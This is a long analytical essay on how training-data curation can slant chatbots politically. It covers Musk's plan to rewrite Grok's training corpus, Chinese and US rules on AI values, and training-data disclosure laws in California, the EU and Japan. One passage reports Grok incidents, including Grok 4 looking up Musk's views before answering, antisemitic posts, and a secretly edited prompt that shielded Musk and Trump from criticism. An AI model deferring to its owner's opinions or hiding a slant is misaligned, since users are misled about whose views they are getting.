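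Users can't easily detect a slant because they see one answer at a time. Suppose a fair model sides with each party on half of a set of disputed questions, and a slanted model sides with one party on 60 percent of them. Someone would need to ask nearly 200 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Researchers can do that, but hardly any user will. Even then, the test wouldn't identify the cause of the slant. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, early versions of Musk's chatbot Grok named Trump, Musk and Putin as the biggest threats to US democracy, and such statements later became milder or disappeared. Users could notice the change, but they couldn't tell from the answers whether the company had edited a prompt, adjusted the post-training or altered the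 data.

Chalkidis used ten questions about accountability to assess the public documents for six series of models from five companies, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen. He found that the documents often left unclear who had decided what the models should value, and rarely explained which objective takes priority when two conflict. They also gave few details about how the companies selected prompts or filtered data. His survey covers post-training, so it provides little evidence about web text, but developers set values most deliberately during post-training.

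The claim that slanted answers change people's opinions has the least support. The experiments described earlier measured what models write, not whether readers change their minds. Readers also hear from newspapers, friends and other chatbots, which could weaken a slanted model's influence. The argument makes a good case that developers have an opportunity to influence opinion, but a weaker case that they have much success.

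### Accidents, declared aims and concealed aims

The argument covers three situations that call for different responses. In the first, nobody intends the slant. For example, Chinese government scripts spread across the web and end up in training sets, or a developer picks example conversations for their helpfulness and they also change the model's answers on immigration. In the second, the developer states its aim, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution and Ai2 does when it lists a filter for "Chinese political values". In the third, the developer selects text to promote a position and does not disclose this.

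The evidence so far is mostly about unintended slants, although people tend to worry most about concealed aims. A developer can't disclose a slant it hasn't noticed, so someone has to measure it first. Even a declared aim can leave a lot hidden. For example, a developer might announce that it will remove errors from its training text without publishing its rules for deciding what counts as an error.

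### Musk's plan to rewrite Grok's training text

On 21 June 2025, Musk announced that his company xAI would use Grok 3.5 to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", then retrain Grok on the result. He said this was because any model trained on uncorrected data contains "far too much garbage". Kumar (2025) reports in *'Too much garbage'* that Musk had also claimed that current AI models suffer from an ideological "mind virus". He asked users of X, his social network, for "divisive facts", meaning statements that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true".

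Some of Musk's plan is ordinary practice. Web text does contain a lot of garbage, and Ai2 had another company's model rewrite maths pages for Olmo 3. Musk's plan differs in its subject matter, since people rarely disagree about whether a maths solution is right. In a reply quoted in Raw Story's *'Far too much garbage'*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the plan "Straight out of 1984" and accused Musk of rewriting history because he couldn't get Grok to share his beliefs. Raw Story adds that research supported one of Grok's unwelcome answers, that right-wing violence in America was more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. A 2020 report had attributed nearly 60 percent of terrorist attacks and plots to right-wing groups and 25 percent to left-wing extremists.

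Another objection is that Grok learned from the same text it is supposed to correct. In Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia*, Taha Yasseri agrees with Musk that Wikipedia is biased, but argues that an AI model has the same problem with its data as Wikipedia has with its editors. A rewriting model can also do harm without any bias. If a share p of the statements in a text are true, and the model corrects a share c of the false ones but wrongly changes a share e of the true ones, the share of true statements afterwards is

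$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)c$$

Suppose a model rewrites training text in which 95 percent of the statements are true, and it corrects 60 percent of the false ones. Accuracy rises to about 96 percent if the model also makes 2 percent of the true statements false, but falls to about 93 percent if it makes 5 percent of them false. The more accurate the original text, the fewer errors the model can introduce before it lowers overall accuracy. Overall accuracy can also hide a political slant, because a model could improve thousands of pages on chemistry while shifting a few hundred on immigration in one political direction.

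Nobody outside xAI has confirmed that the company carried out the plan. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, weeks after the announcement, which seems too little time to rewrite a whole corpus and retrain on it. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists the model's training datasets and methods as undisclosed, and The Decoder noted that xAI had not released a system card. In September, Musk described the process as something Grok already did. According to TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*, he said that Grok used "a lot of inference compute" to examine its source data, decide what was true, false or missing on each page, and rewrite the page. His account doesn't specify how much text Grok had rewritten or which model had trained on it.

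The public can inspect one product of this method. On 27 October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. A day later, Paoli (2025), in *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source*, counted 885,279 articles, many marked as adapted from Wikipedia. Musk had promised to "purge out the propaganda", and later said that Grok had gone through the million most important Wikipedia articles to "add, modify and delete". PolitiFact found that many articles were almost entirely copied, and that the information and sourcing were often worse where Grok had changed them. Grokipedia's existence doesn't show that any version of Grok was trained on it.

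Musk's more recent statements about data concern engineering. Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December 2026, according to the Chinese news article *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (新智元, 2026). In August, Musk had said its training would include all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years, in the hope of building the world's best AI engineer.

### What caused Grok's worst incidents

The known causes of Grok's political scandals are something other than rewritten training text. Two incidents came before the announcement. In February 2025, an employee changed Grok's system prompt so that it ignored sources describing Musk or Trump as spreaders of misinformation. xAI confirmed this, called it unauthorised and reversed it. In May, Grok kept bringing up a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about sport and entertainment. Kumar reports that xAI blamed another "unauthorised modification" and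 did not name the person responsible.

Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 followed a change in its published instructions. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), PolitiFact reports that xAI had just told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek thinks the training probably also contributed, which is plausible because an instruction can only bring out what a model has learned to write. But there is no sign that xAI retrained the model on new text between the change and the posts.

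Later that month, users found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, when the model was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The model also called itself "MechaHitler" when asked for its surname, because a web search had turned up a joke about the earlier scandal. xAI dealt with both problems by editing the prompts.

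These explanations come mostly from xAI and call for some caution, but they fit how quickly the behaviour appeared and disappeared. Of these incidents, the February case is the closest to a concealed aim, since somebody tried to protect Musk and Trump from criticism without telling users. Users discovered the one line in the prompt that was involved. Changing the training text would have taken much longer and left less to find. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) similarly reports that researchers expect more sophisticated methods to be both more pervasive and harder to detect.

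### Governments that set the values

Axios also expected governments to adopt models with preferred answers on subjects such as territorial disputes. China and the United States had both set rules on AI and political values by the end of 2025. China's rules are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect that November. The American rules are in Trump's order and in guidance from the White House budget office, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

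| | Chinese standard | US order and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Generative AI services offered to the public | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| Training data | Developers must reject any source with more than 5 percent "illegal and unhealthy" content and filter the rest | No rule on which text to use |
| Outputs | At least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks | Models must be truthful and nonpartisan, with no intentional ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them |
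| Disclosure | Users get the service's limits and a summary of its models and algorithms | Agencies get a usage policy, a model, system or data card, user guides and a feedback channel, and can ask for more |

The Chinese standard mainly targets services with "public opinion–shaping attributes", so its drafters evidently accept the argument's conclusion. The risk list begins with content that violates "the socialist core values concept". This heading covers pornography and the promotion of terrorism, which many countries restrict, but also inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity. A draft companion standard on pretraining and fine-tuning data, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contains the same category.

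The 5 percent limit applies to whole sources, such as a web domain or an open dataset. Suppose a foreign newspaper's site has 1,000 articles and an assessor decides that 60 of them harm China's national image. The developer must reject the whole site, including the other 940 articles. Assessors also check at least 4,000 items of text by hand, and no more than 160 may fail. For automatic checks, the standard recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. This filtering removes criticism of the government and keeps scripted news, so it should increase the share of state media in the remaining data.

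The standard calls for at least 500 test questions that a general model should not refuse, on subjects including China's system, history and heroic martyrs. A developer therefore can't comply by making its model refuse to discuss politics. The model has to answer while avoiding the listed risks. It is uncertain whether regulators can enforce all this, and the standard's translators doubt that they can enforce the stricter measures, because competition between Chinese developers is so intense.

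China's aims are public, but the standard doesn't require developers to tell users which sources they rejected or which keywords they used. Assessors can inspect those records, so the government can see much of the curation that is almost entirely hidden from the people whose opinions are at stake.

The American order is much narrower and doesn't regulate the private market. Its neutrality rule comes close to banning only hidden judgments, since a vendor may build in an ideological judgment if the user can readily see it. The rule covers only judgments that developers "intentionally encode", so an accidental slant doesn't violate it, although a false answer could still violate the requirement to be truthful.

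The order is less neutral than the rule it sets. It names one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", as an existential threat to reliable AI, and it includes unconscious bias and systemic racism in that ideology. Many social scientists treat those concepts as subjects for research, and informed people disagree about whether a model should accept them. A vendor who wants federal contracts could reasonably conclude that a model slanted toward these concepts is riskier than one slanted against them.

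A vendor can meet the guidance's minimum requirements with a model or system card that doesn't describe how it selected its training text. Vought notes that vendors seldom produce all three kinds of card. For some uses, an agency may request more information, including system prompts, the results of bias tests, pretraining and post-training steps that affect factual accuracy, and changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. The guidance also discourages agencies from demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

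Agencies have put it into practice unevenly. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the principles in May 2026, and *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October memo that makes compliance mandatory and supplies model contract language. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections to a June draft from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Some commenters objected to the term "unbiased AI principles."

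The final GSA clause took effect on 19 October. The disputed term has mostly gone, along with the ban on partisan judgments, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may test the model for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time. The clause gives a small advantage to developers who publish their training data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that a model counts as fully open only if its training datasets are public, and that contractors need not pass on certain rules about foreign control for such models.

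### Objections

Many people think that a developer with a political aim would not alter the pretraining text. The American Prospect (2025) argues that training a model on a politically selected dataset would be extremely expensive and would produce a weaker model, because much less text would be available. The AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury told Axios that changing the data was the most obvious method but "fairly expensive". Adjusting the model in post-training or editing its prompt costs far less.

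Curating pretraining data to change a model's political opinions costs money, but it need not remove much text. Judging by Ceron and colleagues' sample, deleting every left-leaning document, or every right-leaning one, would remove less than 4 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining documents. Whether this would change the model's opinions much is untested. Adding text may be more effective, as it was in *Alignment Pretraining*. A developer that already trains a new model every few months would pay only the extra cost of preparing the text.

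The objection is right that post-training is usually the better place to look for deliberate influence. That weakens the case for concentrating on web filters, but it barely weakens the broader argument, because example conversations and preference pairs are also curated text, and companies disclose even less about the political content of that text than about their web sources.

A more philosophical objection is that no neutral corpus exists for a curator to depart from. This is true, and it is a strong argument against demanding a model with no values at all, as the US order does. It is a much weaker argument against demanding to see the choices. Wikipedia, by comparison, can be checked for bias because its articles are public. Paoli cites a 2024 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found suggestive evidence that Wikipedia articles describe prominent left-leaning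 American politicians more positively than right-leaning ones. Yasseri points out that Wikipedia's disagreements are also visible, in edit histories and talk pages, whereas a reader of a chatbot's answer sees neither the sources nor the arguments about them.

Prospect gives an older example of the difference. The Great Soviet Encyclopedia, published from 1926, was openly meant to show the superiority of socialist culture. Readers who knew this could allow for it, at least in principle. This would have been harder if the articles had reached them as unsigned answers to their questions.

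Competition should limit the problem only if users notice a chatbot's slant, object to it and can switch to a better one. Companies that depend on accurate answers have a strong reason to switch, and a writer for VentureBeat argues that politicising Grok is bad for business customers as well as for other users. But some customers may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, in which case competition would produce several slanted models instead of one fair one. Switching also helps little if the alternatives learned from similar text, and they probably did, since the open datasets have very similar political stances. Competition helps least when a government's rules bind every provider in the market.

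Developers also have good reasons to keep some curation choices secret, since secrecy protects trade secrets and safety filters, but these reasons do not apply to every choice. A company could state whether it filters text by political viewpoint, who approved the criteria and how much text the filter removed, without revealing its data mixture or its list of dangerous biology papers.

The most serious worry, to my mind the hardest to answer on behalf of disclosure, is political pressure.

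A company that publishes its sources and filters gives politicians something specific to attack. Musk was able to criticise Wikipedia for citing *The New York Times* and NPR because Wikipedia shows its references. A government that reserves the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", and to decide what counts as ideological, could use a list of training sources in the same way. The Chinese state enforces its own values partly through access to developers' records.

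Secrecy doesn't remove this pressure, though. A government can threaten a company's contract in private, and secrecy about training makes it easier to hide the result if the company gives in. The American guidance leaves a gap, because agencies may ask a vendor about changes it made to comply with the rules of any government except the US federal government. A developer that altered its training text to please the federal government would have nothing to report under that item, and its disclosure would go to an agency of the same government that had applied the pressure. Public disclosure would at least let other people notice the change.

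## What disclosure laws require and what they have produced

California and the European Union require developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Japan has asked for something similar without making it compulsory. Lawmakers wrote these rules largely to help copyright holders and people whose personal information ends up in a model. The rules are also the main legal way for the public to learn how a company chose the text for a commercial model.

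### California's AB 2013

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and developers have had to comply since 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a developer broadly as any person, company, or state or local agency that makes a generative AI system for public use or substantially modifies one, for instance by fine-tuning it. The act covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the act has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models. It exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

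Developers must post a "high-level summary" on their own websites before each release or substantial update. The act lists twelve items, which come down to these:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range, and their types
- whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
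- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose
- when the developer collected the data and first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Only the ninth item, on cleaning and processing, covers filtering. Developers must state whether they cleaned or processed the data and for what purpose, but they don't have to publish the criteria, the cut-offs or the amount of text they removed. Explaining the purpose of synthetic data is optional.

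The act has no penalties of its own. The state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and Popular AI reports that the state Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to do so. In January, Sokhansanj (2026) noted in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the attorney general had neither brought a case nor issued guidance on how detailed a "high-level summary" has to be. Developers have had to decide for themselves how much detail to give, and the large ones have given little.

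### What four companies disclose about filtering

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. Apart from a remark about reducing personal information, its only description of filtering is that OpenAI uses "a variety of techniques" to process its datasets and improve its models' performance and accuracy. That states a purpose, as the ninth item requires, but almost any filter could have the same one. The dates are also unclear. OpenAI gives 2021 as the year it first used its datasets, although GPT-2 came out in 2019. Perhaps it means only the data for systems that the act covers.

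Anthropic's California document is longer and goes through the items one by one. According to the law firm Goodwin's comparison of the two, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), Anthropic mentions two privacy measures: tools that "obfuscate sensitive data" and post-training that reduces personal information in the model's answers. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, complains that the document leaves out how the company designs its data collection and filters the results, but he thinks it may still be the best of the California summaries.

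Anthropic disclosed more in its European summary for Claude Opus 5, described earlier, where it had to fill in a more specific form, than in its California document. It reported "billions of tokens" of training data in California and more than 10 trillion in Europe, which is thousands of times as much. Johnston also noticed that the California document mentions web crawling and third-party data but not the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned, while the European summary does list physical texts the company acquired. The two documents don't cover the same set of models, so they need not match exactly.

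xAI names broad groups in its California summary, such as public internet data and third-party material, and Johnston finds it about as vague as OpenAI's. Neither his comparison nor Goodwin's includes a California summary from Google. The closest thing is probably Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes a passage from the card that lists sources, including user data, datasets that Google acquires or generates in the course of business, and synthetic data. A list like that has no bearing on which pages the company rejected.

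### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, argues that the act takes its trade secrets, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

The first claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property, and xAI argues in its complaint that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). Sokhansanj explains that the claim depends partly on whether the company could reasonably expect confidentiality when it created the information. The act applies to models released before it existed, which helps xAI. But xAI must also show that the act would force it to reveal a trade secret,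 and OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries, apparently without revealing any.

xAI's claim gets stronger as California demands more detail. On appeal, the state's lawyers argue that the act requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. If they win on that ground, the state may find it hard to later require anything more informative than OpenAI's sentence about processing.

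xAI's speech claim turns the previous section's worry about political pressure into a legal argument. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company say things, and xAI argues that California is targeting biased data to influence the viewpoints xAI's models express. Judge Jesus Bernal rejected the claim at this stage. In the extracts from his order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he notes that the phrase about biased data came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the act regulates models according to their data. He writes that some consumers may use the summaries to avoid models they think are politically biased, and that they are entitled to do so.

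Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they give potential customers information about a product. He therefore applied an intermediate test, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. On 4 March 2026 he refused to suspend the act for xAI while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". He also thought a long list of required items made up for the vagueness of a phrase like "high-level summary".

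Although the ruling went against xAI, Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would win the speech claim, and he left open whether further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. Vague summaries help California against the trade-secret claim because they make the act less likely to expose a secret, but they weaken its defense against the speech claim because it is harder to argue that anybody benefits from reading them.

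The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, and argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair because the act describes its twelve items as a minimum.

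The court had published no decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to grant xAI temporary relief, and the company has to comply in the meantime. The court's reasoning could still affect laws that don't concern training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling that undermines disclosure laws across the country. Sokhansanj names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as two that could be at risk.

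### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. Unlike California, the EU provides a template for the summary, which the European Commission's AI Office issued in 2025. The requirement has applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the first year as a period of support and technical discussions with companies. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to investigate and penalise companies. The fine for a missing summary can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

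The template has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model, states whether the model is a modified version of an earlier one, and gives the date it went on the EU market. The provider also lists the types of data, such as text, images and video, with an approximate size for each. Open Future, which had proposed its own template, wanted precise figures and objects that the official template accepts broad ranges.

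The second part, on sources, is the longest. It has separate fields for:

- public datasets that third parties compiled
- private datasets, whether licensed or obtained in another way
- text scraped from websites, with the names of the crawlers and the top 10 percent of the domains they visited
- data from users
- synthetic data, with the names of the models that generated it

The list of domains could be the most useful field for judging political balance, since it would show which newspapers, forums and campaign groups a crawler visited. A provider that crawled a million domains would have to list about 100,000 of them. However, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the template left it unclear whether to rank domains within each type of data or across all types, and how to measure their size. He warned that this vagueness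 could give companies a reason to disclose less.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the third part covers the aspects of data processing that matter for people's legal rights, such as copyright. Providers describe how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and how they removed illegal content. A classifier that keeps the top 10 percent of web pages would seem to fall outside both fields. Some illegal content is political (several EU countries ban Holocaust denial, for example), so the second field could reveal a little about how a company treats extreme views. Anthropic's entry for Opus 5 is too general to reveal this. Providers can add more information voluntarily.

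The AI Office can verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether a model's training data included any particular work, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*.

### The summaries published in Europe

For most of the first year, large developers ignored the duty. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reviewed the five summaries available and found none from a leading company (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*). They suspected that companies were taking advantage of the gap before enforcement, and later counts fit that suspicion. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 summaries five days after enforcement began (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early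 December, its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80. In August the group had found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, but the tracker now includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

The group believes that another 46 models lack a required summary, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. That judgment is preliminary because a company doesn't always have to write a separate summary for a model derived from another, and outsiders often can't tell which models are derived.

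The tracker grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Of the 64 summaries graded so far, 11 got a B+ or better for usefulness and 27 got a D+ or worse. Most of the 11 come from small or open developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Adobe is the largest company among them. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+. xAI, which is fighting disclosure in court, did slightly better, with a C for Grok 4.5.

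Small teams can evidently fill in the form, so the work involved is not a good excuse for a company the size of OpenAI. But open developers risk less by disclosing, because they publish much of their data anyway and seldom face large copyright claims.

In August, the group listed several faults in the summaries. Most providers named Common Crawl but not which of its dated versions they used, so nobody could look up the pages. No provider named the websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures against illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. In xAI's summary for Grok, the section on illegal content mentioned no measures against child sexual abuse material.

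It can also be unclear which model a summary describes. Google covered families of models with a single document, even where their training differed. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies its account of the types and quantities of data to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If OpenAI changed its filters or data mixture for a later release, readers of this summary could easily miss the change.

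A summary can get a good grade without revealing anything about values. Blankvoort and colleagues based their method on the purposes of the law, especially copyright and data protection, so a provider could earn an A by naming every dataset and crawler without saying how it ranked the pages.

### Japan's voluntary code

Japan published a non-binding Principles Code on 25 August 2026. *AI's Black Box Has Entered the Chain of Title* (Brinsa, 2026) describes it as a comply-or-explain scheme. Companies that offer generative AI in Japan, including foreign ones, either follow each principle or state publicly why they don't, and the government planned to start listing participants in autumn 2026. Companies that accept the code publish an overview of the model's design, training methods, data categories and data collection methods. The code also lets outsiders ask questions, which the California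 and EU summaries do not. A copyright holder preparing legal action can give a web address and ask whether the company trained on material from it, and a user can ask about an existing work that closely resembles the model's output. The company can decline to answer if it explains why. Brinsa expects the companies with the cleanest records to be the most willing to sign up, which is the usual weakness of voluntary schemes.

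### What the rules reveal about values

The table compares what each set of rules requires a developer to disclose about five kinds of curation decision.

| Decision | California | European Union | Japan (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners, in summary | Datasets, crawlers, most-crawled domains, user data | Categories of data and collection methods |
| Filter thresholds | No | No | No |
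| Weights | No, only the number of data points, which can be a range | No, only broad size ranges | No |
| Rewriting | Whether the developer used synthetic data | Whether it did, and which models wrote the data | Not specifically |
| Reasons | Purpose of any cleaning, and how the data serve the system | Only for copyright and illegal content | Not specifically |

Suppose a developer collects 12 trillion tokens of web text and deletes every right-leaning document. Right-leaning documents made up 2.17 percent of Ceron and colleagues' sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data. At that share, if the deleted documents were of average length, about 11.7 trillion tokens would remain. On the European form, the developer would list the same sources and could still report a total of more than 10 trillion tokens. In California, it could write that it had processed the data to improve quality. A reader could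 not tell whether the developer had deleted every right-leaning document, every left-leaning document, or nothing.

If Musk carried out his plan to have Grok rewrite its own training text, the California summary would have to disclose the use of synthetic data, and the European one would have to name Grok as the model that wrote it. Neither would show what Grok had added or deleted. The Chinese government scripts that Waight and colleagues traced through the web would not be listed separately, because they would fall under the entry for Common Crawl.

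California's ninth item is the most useful one for someone worried about values. It requires a developer to state the intended purpose of its data cleaning, so a developer that filtered by political viewpoint but mentioned only accuracy would arguably have published a misleading summary. It could then face a case under the Unfair Competition Law. Nobody has tested that reading, and the state would first need a reason to suspect the filter, which it is unlikely to find in the summary. The item also can't be used against an accidental slant, because a developer that chose its example conversations for their helpfulness can truthfully say so even if they slant the model.

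These laws mostly deal with legal rights, so falling short of other goals doesn't make them failures. Four of California's twelve items concern intellectual property, licences or personal information, and the European template serves people who want to enforce a legal right. California also had broader aims. The law firm Perkins Coie quotes a stated purpose of letting people "compare competing systems and services" and make up for a system's shortcomings. The state now argues in court that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases might come from, but that is very hard to do with the summaries published so far.

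*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces these laws partly to academics who wanted something like nutrition labels for AI. Nutrition labels work because people already know roughly what sugar and salt do to them. Researchers are still running controlled experiments to learn how data sources affect a model's opinions, so even a precise list of sources would leave readers guessing about that effect.

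### Contents and reasons

Will Orr thinks longer lists would not fix this. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), he argues that knowing what a dataset contains gives little insight into why that content is there or how anyone could contest it. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, but outsiders don't know how those crawlers find new pages or which they fetch first, and naming the crawler in a summary doesn't reveal this. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites.

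Orr also objects to developers documenting dataset creation as a tidy series of steps when they actually worked by trial and error, because readers don't learn that the developers could have made different choices. He wants disclosure to cover the practices and standards behind a dataset, and the reasons for them.

Open projects have already published much of this information. Penedo and colleagues explained why they kept or rejected particular filter rules for FineWeb, and Ai2 listed its filter for "Chinese political values". Readers can learn more about values from that one entry than from OpenAI's whole California summary, because Ai2 named a criterion that people can argue about.

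However, a company can invent a respectable reason for a choice after making it, and outsiders would need the data or the model to check it. Even a sincere reason may not address an outsider's concern. Ai2 can honestly say that test scores determined the share of politics in Olmo 3's training text, but someone worried about slant would also want to know how that share affected the model's answers. Orr's proposal would be most useful for deliberate choices, such as a filter for a particular ideology, and least useful for side effects that the developer never noticed.

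### The developers' case against more detail

Developers have a reasonable commercial argument against detailed disclosure. Goodwin calls the selection, cleaning and mixing of data the "secret recipe" of a commercial model and reports fears that rivals could use such disclosures to reproduce a training strategy. Li and colleagues' tests support this concern, since the choice of reference texts alone made a large difference to a model's score. A competitor who learned the right reference set, cut-off and weights could skip many costly trial runs.

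Developers also have a legal motive for secrecy, which they discuss less openly: any source they name could lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic faced a $1.5 billion settlement over its training data, and Orr observes that copyright litigation has given developers an incentive to stay vague. The Law Society of Ireland warns that European summaries may create legal exposure for providers. For society, this is a weak reason for secrecy, since copyright holders can't enforce their rights without knowing who used their work. But it probably explains the content of the summaries better than trade secrecy does, because most companies don't name the version of Common Crawl they used, even though this would tell a rival very little.

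Both motives apply more strongly to some items in the table than to others. Thresholds and weights are the most valuable secrets, and lists of sources carry the most legal risk. The statement suggested earlier, about filtering by viewpoint, would reveal much less of value to competitors and carry much less legal risk, but none of the three sets of rules specifically requires one.

For details that really are sensitive, governments could require companies to report to a regulator instead of the public. Sokhansanj notes that other AI laws already do something like this. California's SB 53, for instance, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and keeps those secrets out of the state's reports. Reporting to a regulator would answer much of the commercial objection, but the public would have to trust the regulator. A government that wanted to influence a model's values would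 also be among the few able to see how the developer chose the data.

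## Documentation, open corpora and outside audits

A disclosure law can make a developer describe its training data, but readers still have to trust the description. Other methods require less trust. A developer can publish the whole corpus, give inspectors access, or hand over records that someone else can check by computation. Researchers can also test a finished model without asking the developer's permission.

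### Datasheets

The best-known form of voluntary description is the datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where even a simple capacitor comes with a document listing its operating characteristics and test results. The paper lists about 50 questions for dataset creators, covering why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it should and shouldn't be used for, and who will maintain it.

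Some of the datasheet questions call for reasons. Creators should state the dataset's purpose and who funded it, and if it is an unrepresentative sample of something larger, they should explain why. The questions on cleaning cover only what the creators did, whether they kept the raw data and whether others can get the software. If a developer had deleted every right-leaning page, an honest datasheet would have to describe that filter, which is more than the European form requires, but wouldn't have to justify it. The question about raw data may be the most useful for an outsider, because anyone with both versions can see what a filter removed without relying on the creators' account.

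Nobody checks the answers in a datasheet, and Gebru and colleagues state that it is not meant to prove what a dataset contains. They expect part of the benefit to come from creators thinking about each choice as they record it, so they advise against automating the process. In their trials at two large technology companies, product teams were likely to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them among the other questions.

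Dataset documentation is often weakest on curation. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined what creators of public datasets had written about them. The documentation was most complete on a dataset's uses, followed by the motivation for creating it. It was least complete on how the data was collected and processed, and often omitted this information entirely.

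### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares what companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's main model as of May 2025. Twelve indicators cover how the company acquired its data. Another five cover the data's size, its languages, its subjects, whether any third party has access to it, and whether outsiders could replicate it from the description.

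| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

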